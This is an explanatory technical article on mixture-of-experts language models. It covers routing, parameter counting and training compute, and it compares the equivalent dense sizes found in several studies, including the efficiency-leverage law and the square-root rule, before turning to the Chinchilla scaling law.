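# Can a small mixture-of-experts model match a larger dense one? Parameters, training tokens and the evidence

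## What is a mixture-of-experts model, and which of its sizes counts?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. Many of the largest recent language models, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, use this design. Such a model has two sizes, the number of parameters it stores and the much smaller number it uses on each piece of input. A dense model, the older and simpler kind, has only one size because it uses every parameter every time. Developers often report that a small mixture-of-experts model performs as well as a larger dense one, but that claim is hard to interpret without knowing which size they counted and what else they held equal.

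### Parameters, tokens, loss and the feed-forward layer

Language models handle text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in an embedding table to get a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. It then multiplies the vector by large matrices of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, the model processes a large body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how bad those predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, which is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 1.39 if it was one quarter. Most scaling studies try to lower the average loss over a large text. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e*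 raised to the power of that average.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks with two main parts each. An attention layer brings in information from other positions in the text. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately by expanding its vector to a greater width, applying a simple non-linear function, and shrinking the result back. By the parameter formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), feed-forward layers hold two thirds of all weights outside the embeddings when the inner width is four times the outer one, as is customary in dense models. Designers put the experts in these layers because they hold so many of the weights. Attention usually stays dense, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes in an introduction to the subject.

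### One token's path through the layer

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and adds a router, a small matrix of learned weights that selects which experts to use for each token. For example, a layer might have four experts and use two per token.

The router multiplies the token's vector by its matrix, which yields one score for each expert, say 2, 1, 0 and −1. The layer keeps the two highest scores and uses the softmax function to convert them into weights that add up to one, by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Since *e*² is 7.39 and *e*¹ is 2.72, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Only the first two experts then process the token's vector, and the layer's output is 0.73 times the first result plus 0.27 times the second. The block adds this output to the vector that went in and passes the sum to the next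 block, which repeats the procedure with its own router and experts.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, write the same steps as

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} g_i \,\mathrm{FFN}_i(\mathbf{x}), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}} e^{s_j}}, \qquad \mathbf{s} = \mathbf{x}^\top \mathbf{W}_{\text{router}}$$

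where **x** is the token's vector, **s** the list of scores, K the set of the *k* experts with the highest scores, and FFN*ᵢ* the *i*-th expert. The two experts outside K have a weight of zero, so the computer skips them and they cost no arithmetic at all.

Some designs instead apply the softmax to all the scores before keeping the top *k*, which in the example would give weights of 0.64 and 0.24. The order matters most when *k* is one, because a softmax over a single score always equals one, and training could not improve the router through that constant weight. The Switch Transformer, a Google model that runs one expert per token, therefore takes the softmax over all experts.

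The router and the experts are trained together on the same prediction errors, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts. The router chooses experts separately for each token in every layer, so two words in the same sentence can go to different experts.

When the router and experts learn together, a few experts tend to end up with all the tokens. An expert that gets slightly more tokens early on improves faster, so the router sends it even more. The other experts' stored weights are then wasted, and the model doesn't benefit from having many experts. The usual remedy is a load-balancing term in the training loss. For *N* experts, the Switch Transformer adds a small multiple of *N* × Σ *fᵢPᵢ*, where *fᵢ* is the fraction of tokens sent to expert *i* and *Pᵢ* is the average probability the router assigns to it. The expression equals 1 when the load is perfectly even and *N* when the router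 sends every token to one expert with probability 1.

Another design choice that recurs in the evidence is granularity, the size of the experts. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed splitting each expert into several smaller ones and activating proportionally more of them, which keeps the total size and the computation per token the same. If a model activates two of 16 experts, splitting each expert into four and activating eight of the resulting 64 raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to more than 4.4 billion.

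The other choice is whether to include a shared expert, which runs on every token regardless of the router. Dai and colleagues meant it to hold common knowledge that the routed experts would otherwise each have to learn. Evidence on whether it helps is mixed. *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), on a model with 80 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, reports that models without a shared expert tend to do worse than models with one. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 training experiments on models of up to 6.6 billion total parameters and found that adding a shared expert left performance unchanged or made it worse. They also found the effect small compared with that of the number and size of the experts, so a comparison with dense models should not depend on it.

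### Where the design came from

The idea is older than the transformer. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained a system of separate networks that each learned to handle a subset of the cases. The system divided a vowel-recognition task into parts that very simple networks could solve. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made the mixture one layer inside a larger network rather than the whole model, and ran only the top-scoring experts, in models with up to 137 billion parameters. In one series they kept the computation per token roughly constant, with four experts active, and raised the number of experts to 4,096. The largest model in the series had 24% lower perplexity than dense baselines with the same computation. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, cut the number of active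 experts to one and raised the total size to a trillion parameters. They hypothesized that the parameter count matters separately from the amount of computation, and most of the work since has built on that hypothesis.

### Counting total and active parameters

Total parameters (*N*) are all the weights the model stores. Active parameters (*Nₐ*) are the weights it uses on one token, which include the weights of the experts that run and all the weights outside the experts, which are always used.

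For example, a model with 40 layers and 250 experts per layer has 10,000 experts. Each expert has 3.3 million weights, and the attention, embeddings and routers together have another 2 billion. In each layer, a router picks eight experts for each token, so each token uses 320 experts.

- Total: 2 billion + 10,000 × 3.3 million = 35 billion.
- Active: 2 billion + 320 × 3.3 million ≈ 3.06 billion.

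By the usual naming convention, this is a "35B-A3B" model. About two thirds of its active weights are outside the experts.

The invented numbers are close to those of a real model. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 40 layers, a vector width of 2,048, and in each layer 256 routed experts and one shared expert with an inner width of 512, according to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026). If each expert consists of three weight matrices, as is common, it has 3 × 2,048 × 512, or about 3.15 million, weights, and all the experts together have 32.3 billion. The nine experts that run in each layer have 1.1 billion weights in total across the 40 layers. Subtracting 32.3 billion from the model's 35 billion leaves about 2.7 billion for everything other than the experts. The active count would therefore be nearer 4 billion than 3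 billion if every embedding weight were included, so the "A3B" in the name, which stands for 3 billion active parameters, is only approximate.

The two standard references on scaling differ on whether to include embeddings in the parameter count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* excludes them, while the 2022 Chinchilla study includes them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. For a model with only a few billion active parameters, the choice can change the count by a noticeable fraction.

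### From active parameters to training compute

Training compute (*C*) is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The standard estimate is

$$C \approx 6 \times N_a \times D$$

where *D* is the number of training tokens. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, gives a short derivation of the six. On the way forward through the model, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The way back, in which the training algorithm works out how to change the weights, costs about twice as much, because it needs one set of gradients for the weights and another for the layer's inputs. That adds four.

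For the 35B-A3B example, trained on one trillion tokens, *C* is 6 × 3 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.8 × 10²² operations. *C* is the same for a dense model with 3 billion parameters trained on the same text. For a dense model with 35 billion parameters, it is 2.1 × 10²³, nearly twelve times as much. The ratio is the same after training, when the model only runs forward. The sparse model and the small dense one then use about 6 billion operations per token, and the large dense one uses about 70 billion.

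Real training runs are longer. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) lists Qwen3-30B-A3B as having 30.5 billion total parameters, 3.3 billion active parameters and about 36 trillion pretraining tokens. The formula gives 7.1 × 10²³ operations for this run, compared with 6.6 × 10²⁴ for a dense model of the same total size.

The estimate leaves out the router and the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text. The router adds little computation. With a vector width of 2,000 and 250 experts, each router has half a million weights, and all 40 together have 20 million. Leaving out the attention term makes the estimate too low for very long documents. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, compared the estimate with a fuller count for texts of 2,048 tokens and found a ratio close to one at every level of sparsity they tried.

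However, models that do the same number of operations per token can run at different speeds, and all 35 billion weights have to fit in memory even though only some are used for each token. Fedus and colleagues matched their sparse Switch-Base model to the dense T5-Base by operations per token. On the same hardware, T5-Base processed 1,600 examples a second and Switch-Base processed 1,000 at best. So the comparison with a 3B model holds well for operations but less well for money or time.

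### "Sparsity" has several definitions

Researchers use a single number to describe how small a share of its weights a model uses, but they define that number differently. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, use the inactive share of all parameters. Abnar and colleagues use the inactive share of experts. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) defines "sparsity" as the *active* share of experts, so a lower number means a sparser model. For the 35B-A3B example, with 8 of 250 experts active, these definitions give the following values.

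| Source | What "sparsity" measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues; Nakamura and colleagues | Inactive share of experts | 96.8% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Inactive share of all parameters | 91% |
| *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* | Active share of experts | 3.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Total feed-forward parameters divided by active ones | 31 |

A reader who takes 96.8% for the inactive share of parameters, rather than of experts, would conclude that the model has 1.1 billion active parameters, about a third of the true number. Abnar and colleagues warn that their measure does not give the active count directly, because it leaves out attention and the other always-active parts. "Activation ratio" is also ambiguous, since in the example it could be 3.2% (of experts) or almost 9% (of parameters).

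Granularity is more confusing, because papers define it on scales that run in opposite directions. Li and colleagues divide an expert's width by that of an ordinary dense feed-forward layer, so finer experts have a lower granularity. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, divide twice the model's vector width by the expert's width, so finer experts have a higher granularity. They note that an earlier study used four times the vector width. An expert of width 512 in a model of width 2,048 has a granularity of 1/16, 8 or 16 under these three definitions, respectively.

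### Four ways to match a sparse model with a dense one

Anyone who compares a sparse model with a dense one has to choose what to hold equal. There are four options, and the choice can determine the result before training starts. For each option, the table describes the dense model that would be compared with a 35B-A3B model trained on one trillion tokens.

| Held equal | Dense opponent | What goes uncounted | Side it favours |
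|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 3B | 32 billion extra stored weights | Sparse |
| Total parameters | 35B | Nearly 12 times the operations per token | Dense |
| Training compute | 3B on 1 trillion tokens, 6B on 500 billion, 35B on 86 billion | Stored weights and the amount of text | Sparse |
| Training tokens | Any size, on 1 trillion tokens | Operations, if the active sizes differ | The model with more active parameters, usually the dense one |

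Most controlled experiments match the two models on active parameters. Li and colleagues make the active experts add up to exactly the size of the dense feed-forward layer, for instance by using eight experts that are each one eighth its size. The mixture-of-experts model still stores more weights than the dense model, and the comparison does not account for them. Sarkar and colleagues cite researchers who consider operations per token alone an inadequate standard of fairness for this reason.

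Matching the models by total parameters instead gives the dense one the advantage. Both take up the same memory, but the dense model applies all its weights to every token. Dai and colleagues treat such a dense model as the upper bound on what the sparse one can achieve.

Equal training compute is the right standard for a developer with a fixed budget of operations and plenty of text, but the formula doesn't count storage. When Sarkar and colleagues fitted a scaling law under a fixed budget of operations, the predicted loss kept falling as the models became sparser, up to the edge of the range they had tested. Under such a budget, there is never a reason to stop adding experts. Comparing models at equal compute also lets the one with fewer active parameters make up the difference by training on more tokens, which helps only if the additional text exists. Extra tokens are the other main way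 to improve a small model, and by the formula, doubling them takes as much compute as doubling the active parameters.

Training both models on the same number of tokens is the natural standard for comparison when good text is scarce. It puts a sparse model at a disadvantage against a larger dense one, because the sparse model took less compute to train and the developer could have used the difference to train it further.

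The formula links three of the four conditions, active parameters, tokens and compute, so fixing any two fixes the third. Total parameters can vary independently of these in a mixture-of-experts model, but not in a dense model, where total and active parameters are the same.

### What "small" usually means

When people claim that a small mixture-of-experts model matches a larger dense one, "small" nearly always means few active parameters. When Alibaba Cloud released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in April 2026, it described the model as rivalling "much larger dense models" and named Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Those two have roughly nine or ten times as many active parameters as the Qwen3.6 model, but fewer parameters in total. Kimi K2 has 32.6 billion active parameters out of 1.04 trillion, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). It uses about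 as many operations per token as an ordinary dense model with 33 billion parameters, but stores some thirty times as many parameters.

The same result can therefore look impressive or modest, depending on which parameters are counted. Dai and colleagues trained DeepSeekMoE 16B on two trillion tokens and found it comparable with DeepSeek 7B, a dense model trained on the same text, at about 40% of the computation. DeepSeekMoE 16B has 2.8 billion active parameters, so by that count it matched a model two and a half times its size, but it has more than twice as many parameters in total as DeepSeek 7B. Tian and colleagues conclude that neither count alone is a reliable guide to how well such a model performs. In this case, the equivalent dense size of 7 billion lies between the two.

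## How large a dense model does a sparse model equal?

In most controlled comparisons, a sparse model performs about as well as a dense model whose size lies between the sparse model's active and total parameter counts. Those two counts can differ by a factor of ten or more. Some experiments put the equivalent dense size barely above the active count, and others close to the total. The equivalent size depends largely on how many experts the sparse model has, how large they are and how long the model trains.

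### Small runs between two dense models

Researchers can estimate a sparse model's dense equivalent by training two dense models on the same text, one matching its active parameters and one matching its total. Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, made this comparison using TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for very small language models. The sparse model has four experts per layer and runs two of them, so 14.77 million of its 21.06 million parameters are active. After one pass through 426 million tokens, its loss on held-out text was 1.5788, compared with 1.6545 for the dense model with equal active parameters and 1.5608 for the one with equal total parameters. Wael trained each model from three random starting points, and the losses varied by only about 0.002, too little to change the order.

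The sparse model's loss was 81% of the way from the smaller dense model's loss to the larger one's. If loss falls linearly with the logarithm of model size, a dense model with about 19.7 million parameters would have matched it. During training, the sparse model's lead over the smaller dense model grew and its gap to the larger one shrank, so a longer run might have raised the equivalent size.

The match in active parameters is inexact because more than half of the active weights in these tiny models are embeddings. Wael adjusted the size of the dense models by widening their vectors, which also enlarges their embedding tables. Outside the embeddings, the sparse model applies about 7.1 million weights to each token, while the dense model matched to it applies only 5.3 million. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better division of weights between the embeddings and the rest of the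 network rather than from sparsity.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, found a much smaller gain. They trained models of up to 85 million parameters on about 14 passes through WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Their main sparse design reached a perplexity of 33.93 in its best run, compared with 34.49 for a dense model with the same computation per token and 29.36 for one with the same total parameters. Measured in loss, the sparse model closed a tenth of the gap between the two dense models.

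This is weak evidence about ordinary mixture-of-experts models, though. Each expert has a single hidden unit, and 12 of 1,024 run on each token. The dense model with equal computation therefore has a feed-forward layer with an inner width of only 12, compared with 1,120 for the dense model with equal total parameters. Ternovtsii and Bilak acknowledge that no practitioner would deploy a layer that narrow. The gain also depends on how the model chooses its experts. Over three seeds, the main design averaged a perplexity of 34.22, while a variant that picks its experts in three successive rounds averaged 34.65, slightly worse than the small dense model. A standard linear router did better, at 32.76, but closed only about a third of the gap between the small and large dense models.

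Experiments at more practical sizes give a higher equivalent dense size. In *CoSMoEs*, Huber, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) trained models for phones and wearable devices on about 1.3 trillion tokens of educational web text and averaged their accuracy over ten standard tests. Each sparse model runs two of eight experts. The phone-sized one, with 1.37 billion active and 3.75 billion total parameters, averaged 51.1%. Dense models with 1.5 billion and 3.61 billion parameters averaged 48.8% and 52.8%. Interpolating between the dense models as before gives an equivalent dense size of about 2.5 billion parameters. A variant that builds each expert from thinner matrices and uses the saved weights for more layers averaged 52.2%, equivalent to about 3.2 billion.

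The wearable-sized sparse model, with 188 million active parameters out of 377 million, scored 43.2%, against 42.9% for a dense model with 380 million. The lead comes from one test, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, on which the dense model scored 52%, barely above guessing. Without BoolQ, the dense model leads by 41.9% to 41.5%.

In the table, the last column shows how far the sparse model got from the smaller dense model's result to the larger one's.

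| Experiment | Dense, equal active | Sparse | Dense, equal total | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, loss | 1.6545 | 1.5788 | 1.5608 | 81% |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 34.49 | 33.93 | 29.36 | 10% |
| Phone size, average accuracy | 48.8% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 58% |
| Wearable size, average accuracy | 39.9% | 43.2% | 42.9% | 110% |

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, extended the equal-active comparison to a sparser model. Its model copies the sizes of OLMoE, which was developed by the research institute Ai2 and has 1 billion active and 7 billion total parameters. Muennighoff (2024) reported when announcing OLMoE that it trained twice as fast as equivalent dense models. Marin gave its own version 64 experts per layer, with 8 active, and trained it and a dense 1B model on the same 2 trillion tokens of text. According to *MoE vs Dense 1b*, the log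 of that experiment, the sparse model did significantly better after the same number of tokens and on three standard language tests. However, it used the hardware less efficiently, so the dense model was ahead for roughly the first 20 hours when the two were compared by elapsed training time. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* also conclude in favour of the sparse model. The run included no larger dense model, so it shows only that the equivalent dense size is above 1 billion parameters.

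### Compute needed for the same loss

Two dense opponents can bracket a sparse model, but they don't show how the equivalent size changes with the design. Tian and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Ant Group, set out to predict that. Their measure is efficiency leverage,

$$\mathrm{EL} = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{sparse}}}$$

where the two amounts of compute are what the dense and the sparse architecture need to reach the same loss. A leverage of 2 means that the sparse model needs half the compute. If both models train on the same number of tokens, compute is proportional to active parameters. A leverage of 7 then means that a sparse model equals a dense one seven times its active size.

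The researchers trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. Before comparing architectures, they searched for the best learning rate and batch size at each compute budget, separately for sparse and dense models. At large budgets, the sparse models did best with considerably larger batches and slightly lower learning rates, which makes sense because each expert learns from only some of the tokens in a batch. Using the same settings for both kinds of model can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

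The main experiments start from a design that runs two of 64 experts plus one shared expert, and change one feature at a time. Most use budgets between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Each model trained on more than three times the compute-optimal number of tokens, to imitate the over-training common in practice.

Tian and colleagues varied sparsity by keeping two routed experts active and raising the number available from 2 to 256, which left the operations per token almost unchanged. The loss kept falling as they added experts, and the sparsest models, with 0.8% of experts active, had the lowest loss at every budget.

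Splitting the experts more and more finely first lowered the loss and then raised it. The best granularity was about 12, which means experts one sixth as wide as the model's vectors. When load balancing was deliberately weakened, coarser experts with a granularity of 6 to 8 did better, so splitting helps only as long as the router can still spread the tokens among the experts. Making the first few layers dense had little effect, as did varying attention's share of the computation from 20% to 50%.

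### The fitted law, with numbers

From the loss curves of all these architectures, Tian and colleagues derived one formula for leverage:

$$\mathrm{EL} = \hat{A}^{\,\alpha + \beta \log G + \gamma (\log G)^2}, \qquad \alpha = a + d \log C$$

Here *C* is the compute, *G* is the granularity and *Â* is a slightly adjusted version of the activation ratio *A*, measured as a share of experts. The fitted coefficients are *a* = 1.23, *d* = −0.0761, *β* = −0.117 and *γ* = 0.0167. The adjustment has two more constants, but one is so large that its term is negligible, leaving *Â* = *A* + 0.0163.

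For an activation ratio of 3.1%, a granularity of 12 and 10²² operations, the calculation goes as follows.

- Adjusted activation ratio: 0.031 + 0.0163 = 0.0473.
- Compute: α = 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 = −0.444.
- Granularity: log₂ 12 is 3.585, so the two terms are −0.117 × 3.585 = −0.419 and 0.0167 × 3.585² = 0.215.
- Exponent: −0.444 − 0.419 + 0.215 ≈ −0.649.
- Leverage: 0.0473 to the power of −0.649 ≈ 7.2.

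The bases of the logarithms, 10 for compute and 2 for granularity, are inferred from the published results. With those bases, the formula gives a leverage above 7 for this design, as the paper predicts, and a best granularity of 11, close to the measured 12. Natural logarithms would give a leverage in the thousands.

Changing one input at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Active share of experts | Granularity | Compute (operations) | Leverage |
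|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 12 | 10²² | 7.2 |
| 25% | 12 | 10²² | 2.4 |
| 0.8% | 12 | 10²² | 11 |
| 3.1% | 2 | 10²² | 5.3 |
| 3.1% | 12 | 10²⁰ | 4.6 |

Sparsity matters most, but with diminishing returns. Because of the added 0.0163, the leverage at 10²² operations cannot exceed about 14, however many experts a model has. For this design, each tenfold increase in compute also raises the leverage by about a quarter.

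The formula fits well within the range of the experiments. Tian and colleagues fitted it only to cases with a leverage below 6, and it also predicted the cases with higher leverage. But the figure of 7.2 is an extrapolation, because 10²² operations is well over ten times the largest budget in those experiments. Tian and colleagues also varied one feature at a time and assumed that the effects are largely independent, which may hide interactions between features.

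Leverage is defined with each architecture using its own best split of compute between parameters and tokens. By the paper's separate formulas for that split, a dense model with 7.2 times the compute of a sparse run of 10²² operations would perform about 5.2 times as many operations per token and train on 1.4 times as many tokens. A leverage of 7.2 therefore only approximately means that a sparse model matches a dense model 7.2 times its active size, but Tian and colleagues use that approximation when both train on the same text.

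Other estimates of the saving vary widely. *Joint Scaling Laws for Mixture of Experts* (2025) expresses it as a percentage of the dense model's compute. A 40% saving corresponds to a leverage of 1.7. The highest mark on its chart for models with up to 32 experts is 70%, which corresponds to a leverage of 3.3. An earlier study of small experts reported leverage above 10, which Tian and colleagues attribute partly to sparser models and partly to using the same training settings for every run.

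### Ling-mini-beta against a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters

Tian and colleagues tested the prediction with a larger model, Ling-mini-beta (called MoE-mini in the conference version of their paper). It has 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones. Its layers have 384 small experts, of which 12 run on each token along with one shared expert. The activation ratio is 3.1% for the routed experts alone and 3.4% with the shared expert. They compared it with a dense model that has 6.1 billion parameters and the same type of attention, and trained both on the same trillion tokens.

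The dense model learned faster at first, but the sparse one gradually caught up, and their final training losses differed by about 0.01. The sparse model used about one seventh of the compute. The paper is inconsistent about which model finished ahead. Its introduction says Ling-mini-beta, the sparse model, had the lower loss, but its account of the training says it nearly matched the dense one.

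The sparse model had a small advantage on the benchmarks, with an average of 45.5 against 44.0.

| Type of test | Number of tests | Dense 6.1B | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 9 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| Professional knowledge | 6 | 44.0 | 44.7 |
| Language understanding | 2 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Code | 8 | 36.9 | 39.8 |
| Mathematics | 9 | 32.9 | 34.7 |
| All | 34 | 44.0 | 45.5 |

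The two models are equal on average, but their scores on some individual tests differ widely. Ling-mini-beta scored higher on 25 of the 34 tests. It led by 29.8 to 23.7 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but trailed by 35.7 to 48.0 on BBH, a collection of difficult tasks that mostly require reasoning in several steps. A user who cares about the skills BBH measures would be better off with the dense model.

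Ling-mini-beta's largest lead over the dense model is somewhat suspect. It scored 51.8 against 35.4 on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test that applies stricter checks to the problems of an older test, HumanEval. Scores should therefore be lower on HumanEval-Plus, but both models scored higher on it, which suggests that the two tests were run differently. Without HumanEval-Plus, Ling-mini-beta's overall lead falls from 1.5 points to 1.1.

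Ling-mini-beta has 0.85 billion active parameters and matched a dense model with 6.1 billion, seven times as many. But it stores almost three times as many parameters in total as the dense model, so at two bytes per parameter its weights take up 35 gigabytes, compared with 12 for the dense model. The experiment supports the claim that a sparse model can match a dense one with far less computation, but not the claim that 0.85 billion parameters can match 6.1 billion, because the sparse model contains another 16.6 billion.

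The result is encouraging but limited evidence for the law. The run took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, for which the formula gives a leverage of around 6.7, slightly below the 7.1 ratio of dense size to active size. But the experiment had only one run per model and one dense model for comparison, so it can't determine the equivalent size precisely. A dense model with 5 or 7 billion parameters might also have appeared to match the sparse one.

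### Estimates from earlier models

Earlier sparse models had lower leverage. Dai and colleagues' DeepSeekMoE 16B matched DeepSeek 7B with about 40% of the computation, a leverage of about 2.5. About two years earlier, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) at Meta compared sparse and dense models in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*. They built four sparse models with 15 billion to 1.1 trillion total parameters, each adapted from the architecture of a dense model with 125 million to 6.7 billion. Every other layer of the sparse models had 512 full-sized experts, two of which ran per token. The team trained every model on 300 billion tokens.

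At modest budgets, the sparse models matched dense ones with about a quarter of the compute. The saving depended heavily on the text. On held-out text from the same sources as the training data, a dense model needed 8 to 16 times as much compute to match a sparse one. On the Pile, a collection from 22 more varied sources, it needed only 2 to 4 times as much. On the mathematics part of the Pile, the largest sparse model barely beat its dense counterpart, with a perplexity of 7.63 against 7.66. A single sparse model can therefore equal dense models of different sizes, depending on the text.

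The sparse models lost their advantage when Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further on individual tasks. On HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters from 58.4% to 74.1%, but lowered that of the sparse model with 207 billion total parameters from 70.5% to 42.2%. They fine-tuned both kinds of model in the same way, and suggest that sparse models may need a different method, such as adjusting only the experts or only the other weights.

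Artetxe and colleagues also found that the advantage shrinks with scale, from about four times at 2 to 6 × 10²¹ operations to about two times at 3 × 10²². Tian and colleagues found that it grows. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that Artetxe and colleagues trained every model on the same 300 billion tokens, which left the experts in their larger models with far less text per weight. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert processes 2 out of every 512, or about 1.2 billion, whatever the size of the model. An expert has about 5 million weights in the smallest model and about 134 million in the largest.

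Tian and colleagues give a similar explanation for another early study that used a fixed dataset and also saw the benefit fade. In their own experiments, larger budgets came with more tokens. Their result is therefore the better guide for developers who have plenty of text, while those who do not may see the benefit fade, as it did in the older study. Neither result shows what happens at the largest scale today. The dense models in Artetxe and colleagues' comparison were trained with up to about 3 × 10²² operations, more than Tian and colleagues used for Ling-mini-beta, and current training runs are larger still.

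### The square-root rule

A popular shortcut avoids all these details. It puts the equivalent dense size at the geometric mean of the active and total counts, the square root of their product:

$$N_{\text{dense}} \approx \sqrt{N_a \times N}$$

The rule goes back at least to a Stanford lecture on Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model from Mistral. Recall's *Stanford CS25*, a summary of the lecture, calls the geometric mean a good rule of thumb for estimating what a model can do. People who run open models on their own computers still quote the rule, though some consider it outdated.

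For Ling-mini-beta, the rule gives √(0.85 × 17.5), or about 3.9 billion parameters. The model matched a dense model with 6.1 billion, so the rule was too low by more than a third. The next table applies the rule to the other models in this section. Where no dense model gave the same result, the matched size is an interpolation between the nearest two. The active counts for the three 2021 models are estimated by adding the weights of the second expert to the size of the dense model each was built on.

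| Sparse model | Active | Total | Dense size it matched | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories model | 14.8M | 21.1M | about 19.7M | 17.6M |
| Wearable size | 188M | 377M | about 380M | 266M |
| Phone size | 1.37B | 3.75B | about 2.5B | 2.3B |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 2.8B | 16B | about 7B | 6.7B |
| Ling-mini-beta | 0.85B | 17.5B | about 6.1B | 3.9B |
| 2021 model, 15B | about 0.15B | 15B | about 0.5B | 1.5B |
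| 2021 model, 52B | about 0.46B | 52B | about 1.9B | 4.9B |
| 2021 model, 207B | about 1.7B | 207B | about 4B | 19B |

The rule works fairly well for models that store up to about six times as many parameters as they use, although its estimates are somewhat too low for the smallest ones. This accuracy is not very impressive, because the active and total counts are close enough that any average of them would be roughly right. For sparser models, the rule's estimates are too low for Ling-mini-beta and three to five times too high for the models from 2021.

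The rule multiplies the active size by the ratio of total to active parameters, raised to the power of 0.5. No other fixed exponent would fit both models, because Ling-mini-beta would need 0.65 and the 207-billion-parameter model would need 0.18. The two differ in many ways that the parameter counts don't capture. Ling-mini-beta has small experts, training settings chosen for sparse models and more than three times as many training tokens. The 2021 models had full-sized experts in every other layer and used the same settings as the dense ones. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026) give a design principle that favours a large total size but also takes into account how many experts a model has and how many of them run.

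Many current models fall between the cases where the rule works and those where it fails. Raschka's *active parameter ratio* lists Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 8.6% of its parameters active and Kimi Linear 48B-A3B with 6.3%, so they store roughly 12 to 16 times as many parameters as they use. For a 35B-A3B model, the rule gives an equivalent dense size of about 10 billion parameters. Tian and colleagues' formula gives about 22 billion for the invented 35B-A3B model from the previous section, trained on one trillion tokens. This is probably too high, because two thirds of that model's active weights are outside the experts, a larger share than in the designs the formula is based on. Both estimates are well above the 3 billion active parameters and well below the 35 billion total, but they differ by about a factor of two.

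## How far can more training tokens make up for fewer parameters?

A small dense model can match a larger one by training on more text, but only if the difference in size is modest. A model half the size needs a few times as many tokens, while a model one ninth the size may never match the larger one. Unlike adding experts, longer training does not increase the number of stored weights. Models in this section are dense unless otherwise stated.

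### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the final losses, now known as the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test their conclusions:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

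*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants estimated from the training runs.

- *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text.
- *A*/*N*^α is the loss due to limited size. A transformer with *N* parameters falls short of the ideal predictor even after perfect training.
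- *B*/*D*^β is the loss due to limited training, since the model learns from a finite sample in a finite number of steps.

Doubling the parameters or the tokens cuts the corresponding term by about a fifth and leaves the other unchanged. As the number of tokens grows without limit, the token term falls to zero and the loss approaches *E* + *A*/*N*^α. Under the formula, only more parameters can lower that limit.

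For a fixed training budget of 6*ND* operations, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens, which lowers one term of the loss and raises the other. The loss is lowest when a small shift between parameters and tokens changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, which happens when α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β. Because the exponents are similar, size and data then contribute about equally to the loss, and a larger budget should raise both at about the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with 67 billion on 1.5 trillion. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from these estimates. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to *C*^((α − β)/(α + β)), where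 *C* is the training compute, so the ratio is nearly constant when the exponents are nearly equal.

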